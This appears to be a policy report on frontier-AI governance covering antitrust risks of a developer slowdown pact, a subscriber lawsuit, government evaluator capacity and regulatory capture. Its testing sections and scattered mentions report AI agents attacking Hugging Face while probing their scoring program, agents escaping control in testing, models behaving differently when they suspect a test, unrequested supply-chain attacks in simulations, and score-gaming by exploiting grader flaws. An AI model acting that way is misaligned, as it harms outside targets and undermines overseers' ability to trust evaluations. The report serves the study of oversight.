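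Two earlier cases suggest how the Commission might judge such an agreement. In a decision published in 2000, it allowed washing machine manufacturers to agree to stop selling their least efficient models, partly because of the environmental benefits. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit competition over cleaner diesel technology. The washing machine decision is a more useful precedent for developers than anything in the American cases, but they would still have to show that customers gained enough from safer models to make up for the wait.

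### Do developers need an exemption?

The developers have taken different positions on a waiver. Amodei asked for one. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start work, according to AP. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and needed no waiver for those talks. Even if he is right, OpenAI may still need protection for a joint slowdown, because the talks reportedly focused on safety cooperation rather than a broader agreement to slow development.

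Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair, said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". In business, a moat is anything that protects a company from competitors. Leading developers could design expensive safety rules together, then have the government impose them on companies trying to catch up. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that legislators and some smaller technology companies have similar worries. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can also influence when a competitor's model clears it.

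Ferguson referred to regulation and an exemption together, so his criticism applies much better to compulsory rules than to a purely voluntary delay. In the example, a company outside the pact could keep releasing models while the four leaders waited, which would gain it three months. It would lose that advantage if the government made the developers' test a condition for every release.

Two former officials also doubt that developers need an exemption. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, argues that existing laws deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Antitrust Division under President Biden, says that companies can deliver safe products without coordinating and that antitrust law already allows legitimate work on safety.

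Developers can answer that a company that slows down alone may lose customers to less careful rivals. In July, leading labs signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. OpenAI did pause some of its training on its own after the attack on Hugging Face, which supports Kanter's argument. But a pact would be meant to prevent the first such attack, not respond to it. Kanter's argument is also less convincing for harm to people who are not customers, because a developer can lose sales by waiting but would not bear all the losses from an accident.

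Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" but accept safety talks. They propose a structure for these talks to use until Washington provides real leadership. Supervised talks would let developers exchange warnings without leaving them free to agree on launch dates. An official attending the talks could stop a discussion that turned to commercial plans. That official would need to know the field well, since a remark about how soon a company can repair its safeguards may also reveal when it plans to launch.

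Most of the Chamber of Commerce's contributors oppose an exemption but would welcome guidance. One wants "prompt (!)" answers to requests for business review letters and FTC opinions, and warns that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another would rather have the government regulate frontier AI before release, arguing that developers have shown they lack the incentive to protect the public. At least one would accept an exemption. These specialists' answers are useful as legal opinion, but the Chamber represents businesses and chose whom to ask.

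### Requests and guidance so far

Woodward has been more open than Ferguson. He said on September 17 that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting, but that none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. The administration was considering updating a 2014 Justice Department and FTC statement on cybersecurity.

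That statement explained that companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats, such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, without breaking antitrust law. It distinguished this from information about prices, output or business plans. Congress added a limited antitrust exemption for such sharing in 2015. An updated statement could help a developer warn others that its model had escaped from a test. According to Mondaq, the 2014 approach probably would not settle how companies may coordinate release dates or the pace of development.

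Developers also lack more general guidance. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. In February 2026 they asked the public what should replace the guidelines, and the comment period closed in May. One group proposed protecting joint research by companies with a combined market share below 25%. A threshold like that would probably not help the leading developers, which together serve much of the market.

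Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* later reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The companies had evidently begun to lobby since Woodward's remarks, but lobbying is different from requesting a business review letter on a specific pact. As of early December, neither agency appears to have published such a request, an answer to one, or new guidance on AI safety. In mid-November, the Chamber's contributors were still discussing guidance as something the agencies might issue.

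### Buist v. Anthropic

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California on September 18. They want to represent subscribers across the country. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, they claim that the companies broke section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve competing products more slowly, and that this makes paid subscriptions less valuable. They seek triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

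The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), their complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It treats Amodei's essay as the proposal, the other chiefs' replies as the acceptance, and Lehane's statement that the companies were already working together as the confirmation. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew of the antitrust risk, and OpenAI's decision not to wait for one as evidence of intent.

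They accept that development may need to slow and do not accuse the companies of inventing the safety concerns, but they call the alleged pact a "shortcut" that replaces "individual accountability" with collective restraint. They say the law does not allow "competitors to decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", an argument that resembles the Supreme Court's reasoning in the engineers' case.

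The plaintiffs' main difficulty may be proving that there was an agreement. Several chief executives can support the same essay without promising one another to delay anything. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and evidence that competitors behaved alike is not enough. Lehane's account shows that three of the companies were in contact, but the talks he described were about safety. The plaintiffs would have a stronger case if they found messages about release dates or limits on training.

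To win damages, subscribers would also have to show that the agreement harmed them. OpenAI had an obvious reason of its own to pause training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Subscribers would have to separate the effects of that decision from those of the agreement and estimate how much better their chatbots would have been without the agreement.

The case was still at a procedural stage in November. SpaceXAI had tried to separate the claims against it from the rest and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on October 27 (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to separate SpaceXAI, according to a November 16 report (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision did not settle whether the companies made an agreement or which legal test would apply to it. If the case reaches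 those issues, developers may learn more from a private lawsuit about whether pacing is legal than they have so far from either agency.

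## Do governments have the technical capacity for these reviews?

UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and a growing budget. CAISI does similar work with about one-eighth of the budget. The EU AI Office has stronger legal powers than either, but only about 40 people in its safety unit. More staff would make reviews faster and more thorough, but evaluators also lack good tests for the most capable models.

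### Money, staff and computing power

The Associated Press reported in November that CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Official documents broadly support both figures. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) says the center got $10 million of the $55 million appropriated for NIST's work on AI. In June, NIST's budget officials used $11.0 million as the current figure (Gates and Szakal, *NIST Budget Update*, 2026). UK AISI's website gives its budget as £66 million a year, which is about $89 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, or eight times $11 million.

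Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found a smaller gap in July, with CAISI getting just over one-sixth as much as the British institute. It counted about $15 million for CAISI by including half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The loan covered fiscal years 2025 and 2026, and the latter ended in September, so one-eighth better reflects current funding.

Both governments plan to spend more. The White House asked Congress for $28.0 million for the center in fiscal 2027, according to Gates and Szakal. That is close to the $26 million that the think tank IFP estimates for a minimal version that runs basic evaluations. IFP thinks the center would need $84 million to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it. A House bill would authorize $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, believes the center needs closer to $100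 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say exactly what the center would require (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*).

Even the full White House request would leave CAISI with less than a third of UK AISI's existing budget. The British government pledged the institute £240 million in its 2025 Spending Review, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports that the October Budget confirmed it. The Treasury did not say what period the new money covers, but if the institute spent it over three years, it would have another £40 million a year.

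Most of this money pays for people. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so CAISI's $10 million would cover at most 28 such employees if it bought nothing else. UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, according to Transformer, and has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT. A small center also depends heavily on individuals. In July, Transformer cited Paul Christiano, then CAISI's head of AI safety, as an example of the center's strong technical talent. Two months later he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, a role that is hard to combine with testing OpenAI's models for the government.

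The EU AI Office is larger than CAISSI, with more than 140 employees, but most of them work outside its AI safety unit. That unit has over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower number, 36, for the unit that evaluates models. These staff have a lot to cover, because providers of the most advanced models must address harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as well as weapons, hacking and loss of control (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

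Outside estimates of the staff the AI Office needs are about four times higher. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that supervising the most powerful models will probably take more than 150 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 by 2030. The office has at least filled its post of lead scientific adviser, which was vacant when Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* appeared. It can also consult a panel of 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

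| | CAISSI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $10–11 million a year | £66 million a year, about $89 million | No separate public figure for model testing |
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | More than 100 technical staff | More than 40 in the safety unit, most of them technical |
| Computing power | No public figure | Priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion | No public figure |
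| Classified work | Security agencies lead it | Close links to British intelligence | Depends on member states for intelligence |
| Access to models | Voluntary, including before release | Voluntary, including before release | Legal power to demand it |

Computing power is probably less of a constraint than staff. Evaluators run a finished model, which takes far less computing than training one. Under IFP's method, computing would account for less than $6 million of its $84 million budget. Fatima Faisal Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, agrees that scarce experts cost more than computing, and adds the expense of computers for handling classified material.

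An evaluator may need classified knowledge to judge a model's answer. If a model suggests a way to make a pathogen more dangerous, the specialists who know whether it would work may be unable to discuss it with an evaluator who lacks clearance. In 2025 the Commerce Department put CAISI in charge of unclassified evaluations (MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*). CAISI can take part in classified testing, but Khan writes that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements it would need did not exist in usable form in June. UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and GCHQ's former chief AI officer became UK AISI's interim director in September 2025. In July 2026 a minister said the institute would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly.

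### What a reviewer needs from the developer

Evaluators need the model both with and without its safeguards. If the public version refuses to write an attack program, they learn that the safeguard worked on that request, but not whether the model could write the program for someone who got around the safeguard. Under their agreements with the American and British institutes, developers have given both institutes versions with reduced protections. A British minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was one of only a handful of organizations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

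Evaluators also need time. An agent that works on a task for two days may make its worst mistake on the second day, and evaluators have to repeat the run to find out whether the mistake was a fluke. Results also depend on the software that gives the model tools and helps it keep track of its work. On the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on unfamiliar interactive puzzles, published two scores for it. The model got 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used features designed by OpenAI. A government evaluator who tried one setup for a week could seriously underestimate a model. The federal review allows up to 30 days, but CAISSI's unpublished agreements may give its evaluators more or less time.

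Internal logs are harder to obtain. Evaluators can record what a model does in their own tests, but the developer holds the records of how it behaved during training and internal use. Those records may show rare failures that a short test would miss. Nothing in the public descriptions of the American or British agreements indicates that the institutes are entitled to them. The public learned from California's lawsuit that OpenAI had reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

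Training information would show whether the test questions were in the model's training data. An evaluator who knows what behavior the developer rewarded can also look for the unwanted behaviors that such training tends to produce. CAISI's agreements cover joint research, which may lead a developer to share some of this information, but no published document requires it to.

The European Union is better placed to obtain documents. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, 2026, less than four weeks after gaining the power to enforce them. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered the safety and security of models, independent external evaluations, and monitoring after release. A provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine. The office does not appear to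 have announced any model tests of its own yet, and testing would require skills that reading documents doesn't.

An agreement can't provide the specialists these reviews need, and specialists in one field can rarely replace those in another. A cyber expert can tell whether a model found a real weakness or a harmless bug. A biologist can judge whether the model's laboratory instructions would work, and a researcher on AI behavior can design a test that the model doesn't easily detect as a test.

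The clearest public comparison of results favors UK AISI over CAISI. Transformer found that the reports OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found but none from CAISI. This fits the difference in resources, but developers choose what goes into those reports, and CAISI may have shared its findings privately. CAISI was still testing models in June after officials told it to stop publishing (Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*).

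### An illustrative workload

As an illustration, suppose a government wants to review 30 models a year and each review takes 12 person-weeks, such as three people working for four weeks. The reviews would take 360 person-weeks a year. If an evaluator works 44 weeks a year, the government needs 360 ÷ 44, or about 8 full-time evaluators.

Eight evaluators would be enough if the models arrived at regular intervals. If four arrive together and the reviews must finish within 30 days, evaluators would have to do 48 person-weeks of work in about 4.3 weeks, which would take about 11 people. A team of eight would need six weeks and finish 12 days late. By the deadline, it could complete two reviews and most of a third, or get all four about 70% done.

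Three developers released four models in the first three days of September 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, according to 9to5Mac. Google followed on September 2 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and a cyber version, according to iClarified, and AFP reported that OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on September 3. The models would not all have needed equally deep reviews, since Google's Flash models are not its most capable. But reviewing them before release would have kept evaluators busiest in August, when many people are on vacation.

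The shortage would be worse for particular skills, because a spare biologist could not fill in for a cyber specialist. If a third of each review is cyber work, the government would need fewer than three cyber specialists on average over the year, but nearly four when reviews cluster.

Hiring enough evaluators for the peak is fairly cheap. Three more would cost about $1 million a year at IFP's rate, which is a tenth of CAISSI's budget but little more than 1% of UK AISI's. This example leaves out the larger expense of building the tests that evaluators run. IFP's plan sets aside $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards, compared with $13.7 million for running evaluations and monitoring the field.

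### What testing cannot yet settle

Some tests have become too easy. METR measures how long tasks take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In May 2026 it said that results above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least that level. A model that can handle 20-hour tasks might therefore look much the same as one that can handle 60-hour tasks. Evaluators can write longer tasks, but to find out how long one takes, they may have to pay an expert to work on it for a week or more. By then developers may have released a better model.

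A test on which models already score at or near the maximum can still show that a model has passed a danger threshold, but not how far past it the model is or whether its successor is more dangerous. This is a serious problem for a reviewer who must decide which of two models needs stronger safeguards.

Models can also recognize that they are being tested, and good behavior in a test is weak evidence if the model might act differently elsewhere. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. According to Anthropic's report on the model, Apollo saw no egregious misbehavior but doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, because the model so often remarked that it might be in a test.

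Bad behavior in a test is also hard to interpret. In September, UK AISI reported on tests of an early version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed a software supply-chain attack on targets outside its task without being asked, according to The Next Web. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. The difference is a good reason to worry about Astra, since both models faced the simulation. But a model that suspects it is in a simulation may take risks it would otherwise avoid, so 29.2% is not an estimate of how often Astra would attack a real company.

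Cheating creates a third problem. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks without cheating, fails 30 and gets the remaining 20 marked correct by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Its score is 70% if evaluators count the cheating as success, 50% if they count it as failure and about 63% if they discard those 20 runs. Whether a rule for models scoring above 60% covered this model would depend on that choice, which few legislators would notice. METR described the time-horizon results it published in June for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

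This kind of interest in scoring has already had consequences outside a test. METR concluded in August that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their evaluation's scoring program worked. Evaluators should therefore count cheating separately, since it may show a high level of skill and is a warning about behavior even when it adds nothing to the score.

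### When the reviewer misses the deadline

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law that would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a launch. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could launch without penalty. Khan argues that such a requirement is only as binding as CAISI's capacity allows, and is weakest when the center is overloaded.

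The workload example supports her. With eight evaluators and four models, at least one model would reach the public without a complete review. A developer could try to avoid scrutiny by launching in a busy month. A model could also miss a complete review without any such plan, because the September releases came close together.

Khan's argument needs a qualification, because OpenAI's proposal would let a developer release a model even after a bad review. CAISI would have no veto either way, but if it missed the deadline, the developer would not have to publish CAISI's findings or explain how it responded to them. Congress could recover some of this information by requiring CAISI to finish a late review and publish it after the launch. The developer could then still add safeguards to a model that runs on its own servers, but for an open-weight model, the findings might come too late.

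The opposite rule would make developers wait however long the review took. They would have a strong reason to support a larger budget for CAISSI, but also to press its staff for a quick approval. Some evidence from medicine suggests that deadlines can affect the quality of reviews even when missing one does not lead to automatic approval. Carpenter and colleagues' *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) found that drugs the US Food and Drug Administration approved in the two months before its deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. The agency's staff disputed the data.

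American merger law offers a compromise. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and usually wait 30 days. If officials do nothing, the companies can go ahead. But officials can ask for more information, which extends the wait, and they can still sue after the merger. Khan suggests a similar time-limited extension for AI reviews. In the workload example, two more weeks would let eight evaluators finish all four reviews. A law allowing this would need to cap the extension and require a written reason, or an underfunded reviewer could use an extension for every model.

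### How to add capacity

Higher pay would address the shortage most directly. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. IFP bases its estimates on a salary of $195,200, at the top of the ordinary federal scale, and recommends paying senior researchers more through special hiring powers. OpenAI had proposed hiring powers that would let CAISI recruit quickly and offer competitive pay, but Khan argues that such powers would speed up hiring without closing the pay gap with industry. Dagens PS similarly blames the EU's rigid salary scales for its slow recruitment. No government is likely to match the leading developers' pay, but it may not have to, because some researchers would probably accept less money for the chance to study unreleased models from every developer.

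Secondments (temporary postings from other employers) are better suited to peaks in workload. Kratsios wants experts to come for "tours of duty". Staff on loan from other agencies could fill the gap of three evaluators for a month, although IFP considers such loans too piecemeal to support even a minimal CAISI. Researchers on loan from developers know the most about frontier models but are hard to use when reviews cluster. They should not review their employer's model, and other developers would object to giving a rival's staff access to theirs.

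Automated testing would reduce the work in each review. UK AISI has built Inspect, an open-source platform for running evaluations that many outside testers can also use. If automation cut a review from 12 person-weeks to eight, a team of eight could finish four reviews within 30 days. IFP warns that evaluators still have to try different setups and read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly. Another AI model could read those pages first, but people would have to check its work for mistakes, especially if it came from the developer under review. Automation also does little to make a test harder when it has become too easy.

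Contractors could help most with classified work. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MITRE's national security center and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to check classified evaluations. These centers already have secure buildings, technical staff and Defense Department contracts, and because their outside work is limited, they don't depend on developers for money. Involving them would lengthen the process, so the government should probably have them help design tests well before a model arrives.

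Sharing work between institutes looks like the cheapest option. CAISSI and UK AISI have a memorandum on sharing research and testing. In a busy month, one could run the biological tests and the other the tests of AI behavior. Both could run the cyber tests because those matter most to the current American review. Henna Virkkunen, who oversees technology policy at the European Commission, has also called for closer cooperation among national AI safety bodies (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

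But developers cooperate with the American and British institutes voluntarily, and they might share less if the results could reach the AI Office, which can use evidence to fine them. The two institutes could avoid much of this problem by sharing test methods with the AI Office and keeping the results for individual models confidential. The office would then save the cost of developing tests, but it would still need enough people to run them.

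## How does a reviewer come to serve those it reviews, and what prevents it?

Even without bribery, a reviewer can start to favor a developer if it needs the developer's information, hires its former staff or depends on its fees. It may also gradually adopt the developer's view of which risks matter. The best evidence on prevention comes from outside AI. In a large experiment in India, pollution auditors reported far more honestly once the plants they inspected no longer chose and paid them. Taxpayers fund CAISSI, but in 2026 the White House removed one of its directors and stopped its publications. There is little public evidence that developers wanted either action.

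### Three accounts of capture

The classic account is the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argues that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Suppose a rule earns ten companies $100 million a year at the expense of 100 million consumers. Each company gains $10 million, enough to pay for a lobbyist, but a consumer who loses only a dollar has little reason to find out why. Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be higher where farmers owned many trucks, and lower where railroads depended on short hauls, for which trucks were serious competitors.

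Stigler's account partly fits frontier AI. A handful of companies have billions of dollars at stake in how strictly the government tests models, while the benefits of good testing are spread across the public. But Stigler expected established companies to seek rules that keep competitors out, whereas a developer can gain just as much from a reviewer too weak to find problems.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole focused on the reviewer's private information in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). In their model, Congress relies on an agency to oversee a company that knows its own costs. The agency sometimes discovers those costs and can then report them to Congress or pretend it found nothing, but it cannot invent evidence. A company with low costs earns extra profit as long as Congress thinks its costs might be high, so it will share some of that profit with the agency in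 return for silence.

Congress can prevent this by rewarding the agency for disclosure at least as much as the company could reward it for silence. Suppose the company gains R dollars if the agency stays silent, and must spend 1 + λ dollars to give officials a benefit they value at one dollar, because favors such as future jobs are an inefficient way to pay them. The company can then offer officials a benefit worth at most R/(1 + λ) to them, so the reward for disclosure must be at least that large. If R is $10 million and each dollar of benefit costs the company ten dollars, the reward must be at least $1 million. In the model, Congress can also reduce R by letting the company keep less of what it saves through lower costs. Laffont and Tirole conclude that groups that gain from keeping Congress ignorant have more power than groups that gain from informing it.

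The same reasoning applies to dangerous capabilities. If only one evaluator knows that a model gives real help with a cyberattack, the developer benefits from that evaluator's silence and can legally offer them a later job at several times a federal salary. That silence would be less valuable to the developer if a second team might repeat the test, because the finding could come out anyway.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013) partly because they thought people alleged capture too readily. Carpenter's chapter on detecting capture sets a demanding standard. The accuser should say what the public interest required, in terms others could dispute, and show that policy moved away from it toward what the industry wanted. The accuser should also show that the industry deliberately pushed for the change and caused a good part of it. Carpenter and Moss also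 distinguish weak capture, where regulation still does more good than harm, from strong capture, where the public would be better off without it. Most reviewers with some industry bias are probably worth repairing rather than abolishing.

Groups other than AI developers might also try to steer a reviewer. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the economic interests of lawyers, media companies, healthcare providers and many other established groups. They could press a central regulator to hold the technology back for reasons unrelated to safety.

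### How reviewers come to depend on industry

According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), capture is more likely when a technology changes quickly, companies know much more than officials, and a few companies hold most of the resources. All three conditions apply to frontier AI. Officials who realize how little they know ask for help from the people who know most, and many of those people work for the companies under review.

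Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, studied how this influence works. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Most of the experts were in the United States, working in universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and Congress. The researchers did not approach anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose models. They showed the experts a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

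| Channel | Interviews that raised it, of 17 | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies promote their own safety policies as a starting point for regulation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists meet officials privately or at dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | University researchers rely on companies for computing power |
| Information management | 9 | A company withholds details of its training data |
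| Status | 7 | Executives dismiss outside experts as out of date |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for sponsored articles or help host media events |

A former congressional staffer said companies like to fight over technical details because such arguments can favor the side that produces the statistics, as the military does in debates about strategy. A testing body that relies on a company's measures, as CAISSI partly does with Scale AI's chemistry benchmark, also adopts the company's judgment about what to count.

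Experts disagreed about whether movement between government and industry was already a serious problem. One compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, when nearly all credible experts had links to the industry. Paul Christiano's career shows how small the field still is. He led work on model alignment at OpenAI, went to CAISI, and then joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. His job there is to supervise OpenAI, so the move may well serve the public.

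Shared ways of thinking are harder to detect. One researcher noted that AI auditors speak at the same events as the companies they assess. But nobody in the study suggested that officials had come to identify with the AI industry, as scholars say some financial regulators did with banks before the 2008 crisis.

Most interviewees did not believe that industry had already captured American AI policy. The majority feared weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors. One of the three doubted that developers were doing so, because they had not yet commercialized their products successfully. That reason no longer holds, since the leading developers now earn billions of dollars a year.

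The study counted how often experts raised a channel, which doesn't measure how much that channel changed policy. The sample was small and not random, and the prepared list may have influenced the answers. The interviews also took place before CAISI signed its first testing agreements, so they concern how rules are made more than how models are tested. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues instead looked for signs of corporate influence in news articles about major AI events. They identified 27 patterns, many of them familiar from the tobacco, drug and oil industries, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News coverage can reveal public campaigns, but it would rarely include a private conversation between an evaluator and a developer.

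### CAISI's leadership and publications in 2026

Collin Burns left Anthropic, gave up valuable stock and moved across the country to become CAISI's director in April 2026, according to The Next Web. The White House forced him out after four days. Accounts differ on whether it fired him or asked him to resign, but the reported reason was his connection to Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration.

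Burns had a real conflict of interest in any test of Anthropic's models, which could make this look like a defense against capture. But the usual remedy, keeping an official out of decisions about a former employer, would have let him work on every other developer's models. The administration apparently had no similar objection to Christiano's past at OpenAI.

Chris Fall, a neuroscientist who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, replaced Burns and resigned after three months. Officials did not explain why, according to Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* counts him as the third head of testing to leave in about a year. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became the center's acting director, and there was still no permanent leader in November.

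CAISI's public reports stopped in June, the week after the president signed Executive Order 14409. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the center to halt them while the government carried out the order, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal (republished by Hindustan Times). White House officials had also told the center to remove its May announcement of the Google, Microsoft and xAI agreements, which explains why Reuters found the page missing.

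The White House said in August that it had finished designing the review required by the order, but CAISI was still not publishing in November. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that CAISI's earlier public work included assessments of Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. It also reports that the White House left CAISI out of Gold Eagle, which coordinates federal reporting of software vulnerabilities.

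The center also had little influence over the summer's biggest decision, the Commerce Department's suspension of Anthropic's models. Transformer reported that the center seems to have tested the models days earlier. But the suspension resulted from a struggle among people with access to the president, including his chief of staff, the Treasury secretary and several business leaders.

*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) describes informal reporting to a White House office, which could weaken the center further. No public document appears to set out what the center's officials must report, or whether the White House can change a finding. With a formal reporting line, Congress could at least ask who had approved a change.

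### Political control or industry capture?

Political control and industry capture can both keep a reviewer from publishing everything it finds, but they need different remedies. Barring CAISSI from taking developers' money would not stop the White House from blocking a report, and a director with a secure job could still depend on developers for evidence.

By Carpenter's standard, the end of CAISI's reports is a poor example of industry capture. The public lost useful information, and some developers may have benefited because their models' weaknesses stayed private. But there is no good evidence that developers caused the reports to end. OpenAI was talking to officials about preserving CAISI's power at the time. The Wall Street Journal's sources described a contest inside the government, in which Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to count for more in model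 evaluation. OpenAI's support for CAISI was also in its own interest, since under the company's proposal the center could evaluate models but not block them.

Industry could still influence the center through the White House. Trump's first AI advisers this term, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, were technology investors. Sacks warned in June that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment. If the White House toned down one of the center's findings at a company's request, political control would have become a means of industry capture. Congress could detect this by comparing the draft and final reports, both of which it has the power to demand.

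There is also a reasonable argument for bringing the center closer to the president, since it might gain prominence and funding. CAISI had technical knowledge in June but little say in what happened, and the president's advisers might listen to a tester they know before they decide. Britain offers some support for this. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer considers the institute more influential across government than CAISI. Despite this closeness, UK AISI published the July test results that embarrassed it.

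The argument about money is weaker, because CAISI may not have needed the new arrangement to get a larger budget. The White House had asked Congress for one before the informal reporting began. Critics could accept a close relationship if CAISI kept the right to publish without permission.

### When the government is a customer or an opponent

The American government buys AI models from the companies it reviews, and in 2026 it was also in a dispute with one of them. In February the Pentagon effectively blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Even so, the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web, and the White House opposed the company's plan to give more organizations access to the model.

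These roles could bias a review in either direction. An agency that relies on a model may be reluctant to find it unsafe, while one that uses it for hacking may want few others to have it and so have a reason to call it dangerous. The NSA's director faces both temptations because he decides, under Executive Order 14409, which models count as covered frontier models.

A dispute creates suspicion even when officials act in good faith. The Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's models in June, four months after the Pentagon blacklisted the company, and published no reasons at the time. The reported bypass may have justified the suspension, but outsiders could not tell whether the government would have treated another developer the same way. Other developers had reason to wonder what would happen if they refused a government request.

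To reduce the risk of capture, the people who test a model should have no part in buying it or negotiating with its developer, and they should set the threshold for a serious finding before they see the results. A second institute could repeat the most important tests. UK AISI had access to both Mythos and Fable before release, so it could have provided a useful comparison. It is independent of American politics but would still be exposed to political pressure in Britain.

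### Auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes the best test of who should choose and pay an auditor, which took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state already required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who could lose the business by reporting a violation.

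The researchers worked with the regulator on an experiment involving 473 plants over two years. They left 240 under the old system and randomly assigned 233 to a new one. In the new system:

- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random;
- a central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee;
- other engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements; and
- in the second year, auditors earned more for accurate reports.

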